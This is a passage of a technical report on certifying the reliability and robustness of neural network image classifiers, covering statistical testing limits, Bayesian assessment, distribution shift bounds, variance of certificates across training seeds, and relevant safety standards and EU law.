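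Their statistical model has two parameters, the probability p that an execution of the software fails and the probability c that it fails if the previous execution did. Independence means c = p. If the software runs once per frame, with p = 10⁻⁴ and c = 0.9, the probability that five given frames in a row are all wrong is pc⁴, or 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. Under independence it would be 10⁻²⁰. A million frames still contain 100 errors on average, but these occur in about ten streaks of about ten frames each. There are fewer separate incidents, but a system that averages over a few frames is less likely to correct them.

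Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test. After a correct frame, the next one fails with probability about p(1 − c), so the number of failure-free frames needed for a given bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c). Showing p < 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence takes 46,000 independent frames, but 460,000 if c = 0.9. c cannot be estimated from a test without failures, because it describes only what happens after a failure. It is therefore safer to treat each separate journey or scene, instead of each frame, as one trial.

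Salako and Zhao found that a test with a few failures can justify more confidence than one with none. A clean record could come from reliable software or from software whose rare failures come in very long runs, and isolated failures are evidence against long runs. They also found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the software, a long enough failure-free test will reduce that confidence.

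Noise can also repeat from frame to frame. Dirt on a lens or a damaged pixel affects every frame in much the same way, so a million frames may contain only one independent draw from the noise distribution.

When an attacker chooses each input after seeing how the system responded to earlier ones, the trials are not independent and the distribution of inputs depends on the network's weaknesses. An average over the normal operational profile therefore no longer applies.

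### How small a failure rate testing can show

By the zero-failure rule, showing with 99% confidence that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure, or about 525,000 years if each trial is an hour of operation. Butler and Finelli show that even the expected time to a first failure is too long to wait. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

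These calculations assume tests in real time, but a network can process images much faster than a camera takes them. At 10,000 small images per second, 4.6 billion runs take just over five days. Testers can therefore bound the failure probability at a *single* image below 10⁻⁹, because a computer can generate independent noise for each run and use the clean prediction as the reference.

Supporting the same claim about the operational profile would take 4.6 billion independent labelled inputs. Even if only one label in a million were wrong, a perfect classifier would appear to fail 4,600 times. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) made a similar point about software in general. Cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the limit on such claims is now often doubt about the test equipment and how it decides which answers are correct.

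Finding and repairing faults doesn't remove the need for long tests. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of an experimental program as its developers removed bugs. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Retraining a network is less predictable than fixing one bug, because it can change answers that were already correct.

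Combining several networks reduces failures less than it would if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two networks each misclassify 1% of inputs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.01% of inputs. But if all the errors fall on a difficult 2% of inputs, and each network independently gets half of those wrong, both are wrong on 0.5% of all inputs, 50 times as many.

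### What earlier evidence can add

An engineer usually knows something about a system before the final test. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but it changes what confidence means. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) contrasts the classical and Bayesian meanings. In the classical sense, which the zero-failure rule uses, 95% confidence means that a test result this good would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the failure rate were above the bound. In the Bayesian sense, it means that the failure rate is below the bound with probability 95%, given the test result and the assessor's earlier beliefs.

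In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an assessor with no useful earlier beliefs could conclude from failure-free testing. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A clean test of 1,000 hours gives a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without failure, but only a 0.1% chance of another million. To reach a median time to failure of a million hours after that test, the assessor would have to have believed something close to that figure beforehand.

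A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify, so conservative Bayesian inference starts from only a few beliefs. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), it uses the most pessimistic result from all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs.

Suppose that an assessor has confidence θ, before the test, that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a larger value b. The most pessimistic prior places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n runs without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim are about

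θ/(1 − θ) · e^(n(b − ε)).

With θ = 0.9 and ε = b/10, reaching 99% confidence takes about 2.7/b runs, compared with 4.6/b for the classical rule. With θ = 0.5, it takes about 5.1/b. For b = 10⁻⁹, even an assessor who was already 90% sure that the failure probability was at most b/10 needs about 2.7 billion runs.

Earlier evidence can also support the claim that software has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice and formal proofs are better evidence for this claim than for any particular failure rate. For an image classifier, the claim is credible inside a certified ball, where a worst-case proof shows that p = 0 unless the proof or the software has an error. It is hardly credible over the classifier's whole operational profile, since image classifiers are known to make mistakes.

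Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that engineers can build products other than software to withstand more stress than they will meet in use. This argument depends on continuity, meaning that a small change in conditions has a small effect, and software generally doesn't behave that way. The scores of a network with a proven small Lipschitz constant L do change gradually, so the margin works like a safety factor against small disturbances. The margin doesn't show that the original prediction was correct.

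When testing can't provide enough evidence before release, a developer can limit how much the system is used at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which deploys vehicles in stages. Safe operation at each stage provides evidence for predicting safety at the next, and the early stages keep the total risk small.

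### When the real distribution differs

A probabilistic guarantee holds for the distribution in its statement, and real noise will never match that distribution exactly. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the difference matters. Suppose the tester assumed one distribution of noisy images, while the system meets another. The Wasserstein distance W between them is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the assumed images to turn them into the real ones. If the margin g has Lipschitz constant L, then for any γ > 0,

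P(g ≤ 0 in use) ≤ P(g < γ under the assumed distribution) + (L/γ)·W.

To prove this, we pair each assumed image with the real image it moves to. If the real image's margin is zero or negative, then either the assumed image's margin was already below γ, or the move lowered it by at least γ, which requires a distance of at least γ/L. Since the average distance is W, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction LW/γ of the images move that far.

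With L = 1, γ = 0.5 and W = 0.01, the second term is 0.02. If testing shows that the margin falls below 0.5 with probability at most 10⁻⁶, the bound for actual use is about 2%, roughly 20,000 times the bound from testing.

A distance of 0.01 is very small. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.10018 moves the distribution of Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image that far. This change is almost harmless, and with L = 1 and a mean margin of 1.0 it raises the Gaussian bound on p by only about a fifth. Other changes of the same size do more damage. For a linear classifier with the same values, an average movement of 0.01 is also enough to bring the 1.3% of draws with the smallest margins to the decision boundary, so the bound of 2% is not far from the true worst case.

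A tester who knows more about how the distributions differ can get a better bound. The examples in the table start from a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the assumed distribution.

| What the tester knows | Bound on the failure probability in use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No event is more than c times as likely as assumed | c·p | 10⁻⁵ for c = 10 |
| No event's probability differs by more than Λ | p + Λ | 0.001 for Λ = 0.001 |
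| The average movement is at most W | P(g < γ) + LW/γ | 0.02 for the values above |
| No image moves by more than s | P(g ≤ Ls) | Still 10⁻⁶ if that is the probability of a margin of at most Ls |

The last row is the most useful for rare failures, because it adds nothing for images that already have a large enough margin. It also needs the strongest evidence, because a limit that holds for every image is harder to estimate from data than a limit on average movement.

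Randomized smoothing gives a similar result for changes in the operational profile, without a Lipschitz bound for the base network. The probability that the base network classifies a noisy copy correctly has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), which is 0.8 for σ = 0.5. If the inputs shift by an average of 0.01 without changing class, accuracy on noisy copies falls by at most 0.8 percentage points. This guarantee is useful for a classifier with 90% accuracy, but it is too loose to support a claimed error rate of one in a million.

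Natural variation is usually far too large for these bounds. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8. With L = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous. For changes such as fog, dusk or a new camera, the engineer needs test images from those conditions.

### Searching for unfavourable noise

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the noise distribution is unknown. It considers a set of distributions and looks for the one under which the prediction is least likely to stay the same. If the set includes every distribution in a ball, the result is worst-case robustness, because one of the distributions always returns an adversarial example. The result therefore depends on which distributions the tester allows.

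The method trains a mixture of Gaussians to reduce the network's margin. It generates low-resolution noise, enlarges it to the image's size and limits every change to a given radius. The noise may be the same for all images, or it may depend on the true class, the image or both. The table shows how often a ResNet-18's predictions stayed correct under noise, for CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly without noise.

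| Perturbation | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Learned, same for all images | 97.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Learned, depends on class | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| Learned, depends on image | 98.7% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.8% | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| PGD attack | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

At the largest radius, uniform noise changes fewer than 3% of predictions, while learned noise changes up to 35%. A test with uniform noise could therefore badly underestimate how often another kind of random disturbance causes failures.

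Wang and colleagues' estimate isn't a proven lower bound on survival, though they call it conservative. Their search can miss the worst distribution, and the table suggests that it did. Image-dependent noise includes noise that is the same for all images as a special case, so the worst image-dependent noise should do at least as much damage. Yet the search found image-dependent noise with 84.2% survival and noise common to all images with 73.3%. The method is best at showing that a network is fragile, because a high score might only mean that the search failed to find the worst noise.

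### One certificate, one set of weights

A certificate applies to the exact network the verifier analyzed. A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped training each one when its accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

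The networks' accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But the share of images that the verifier could certify at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For detecting frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

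The MNIST result partly reflects the choice of radius. The mean share fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so near 0.007 a small difference in a network's typical certified radius changes the share a lot. A standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a variation of about 0.001 in that radius, or 14%. The study also counts proofs, so some of the variation may come from how easily the verifier could complete them for each network within five minutes.

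Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported gains in certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 percentage points, well below the variation on MNIST. This is a good reason to report results for several seeds, but it doesn't show that the earlier gains were due to chance, because those papers used other networks and radii, and often far more than 100 images.

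They also warn against choosing the seed with the best result. On MNIST, networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other, with correlations above 96%, but on the Mars images the correlation was as low as 31%. Each individual proof remains valid however the developer chose the network. But the certified share is likely to be too high on the images used to choose it, so the developer has to measure the share again on new images.

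Retraining, fine-tuning or compressing a network changes its weights, so the developer has to certify it again. However, if no score changes by more than e anywhere in the certified ball, the margin falls by at most 2e, so the old proof still holds wherever it established a margin greater than 2e. Evidence from operation can also carry over in part. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes methods that use a vehicle's record before an update as evidence about its safety afterwards, on the assumption that the update is an improvement.

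### What standards and law ask for

General safety standards have long included statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, its strictest level. The standard also acknowledges that such tests can rarely demonstrate extremely high reliability. For systems that act on demand, SIL 4 requires a failure probability below 10⁻⁴. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 independent demands without a failure. For continuous systems, SIL 4 requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 460 million hours without a failure.

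Standards therefore rely heavily on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that experts still didn't agree on what failure rate one could infer from following the practices for a given level. They criticized DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, on similar grounds. In their view, it accepted other evidence because nobody could prove the required failure probability, even though that evidence wasn't sufficient either.

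The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second, from 2023, covers formal methods such as worst-case verification. ISO has been developing a third part on statistical methods. The series helps an engineer choose and describe an assessment, but it doesn't set an acceptable failure probability for every application.

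In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists or works with people, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks applicants to define the system's operating conditions, quantify how well its performance carries over to new data, and show that small input changes don't make its outputs unstable. A Lipschitz bound or a certified radius could support the stability claim, but neither would show that the training data represent real flights.

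Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect the system against adversarial examples. Article 15 does not specify a failure probability, certified radius or method of proof. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

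These rules leave the acceptable level of risk largely to the application, so the engineer has to justify the level chosen. Zhao mentions two common principles: reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and making a new system at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. A guarantee for the network can help justify the risk under either principle if it addresses the source of that risk.

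### Matching the guarantee to the risk

The table shows which claims each guarantee can support. Every entry also depends on the system-level assumptions about independence and backup components.

| Guarantee | Sensor noise | Natural variation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled bound on p at one input | Yes, for the tested noise distribution | No | No |
| Lipschitz bound with sampled mean margin | Yes, down to very small p for Gaussian and similar noise | No | Only within the radius g/L |
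| Worst-case radius from a verifier or smoothing | Yes, for any noise shorter than the radius | Only for changes smaller than the radius | Yes, within the radius at the certified input |
| Error rate on new labelled inputs from the operational profile | Yes, if the test includes the real noise | Yes, for conditions that the sample represents | No |
| Proof over a generator's images | Only if the generator models the noise | Yes, as far as the generator matches reality | Only for changes within the analyzed set |
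| Search for unfavourable noise | Can reveal fragility but not rule it out | Only for variation within the searched set | No |
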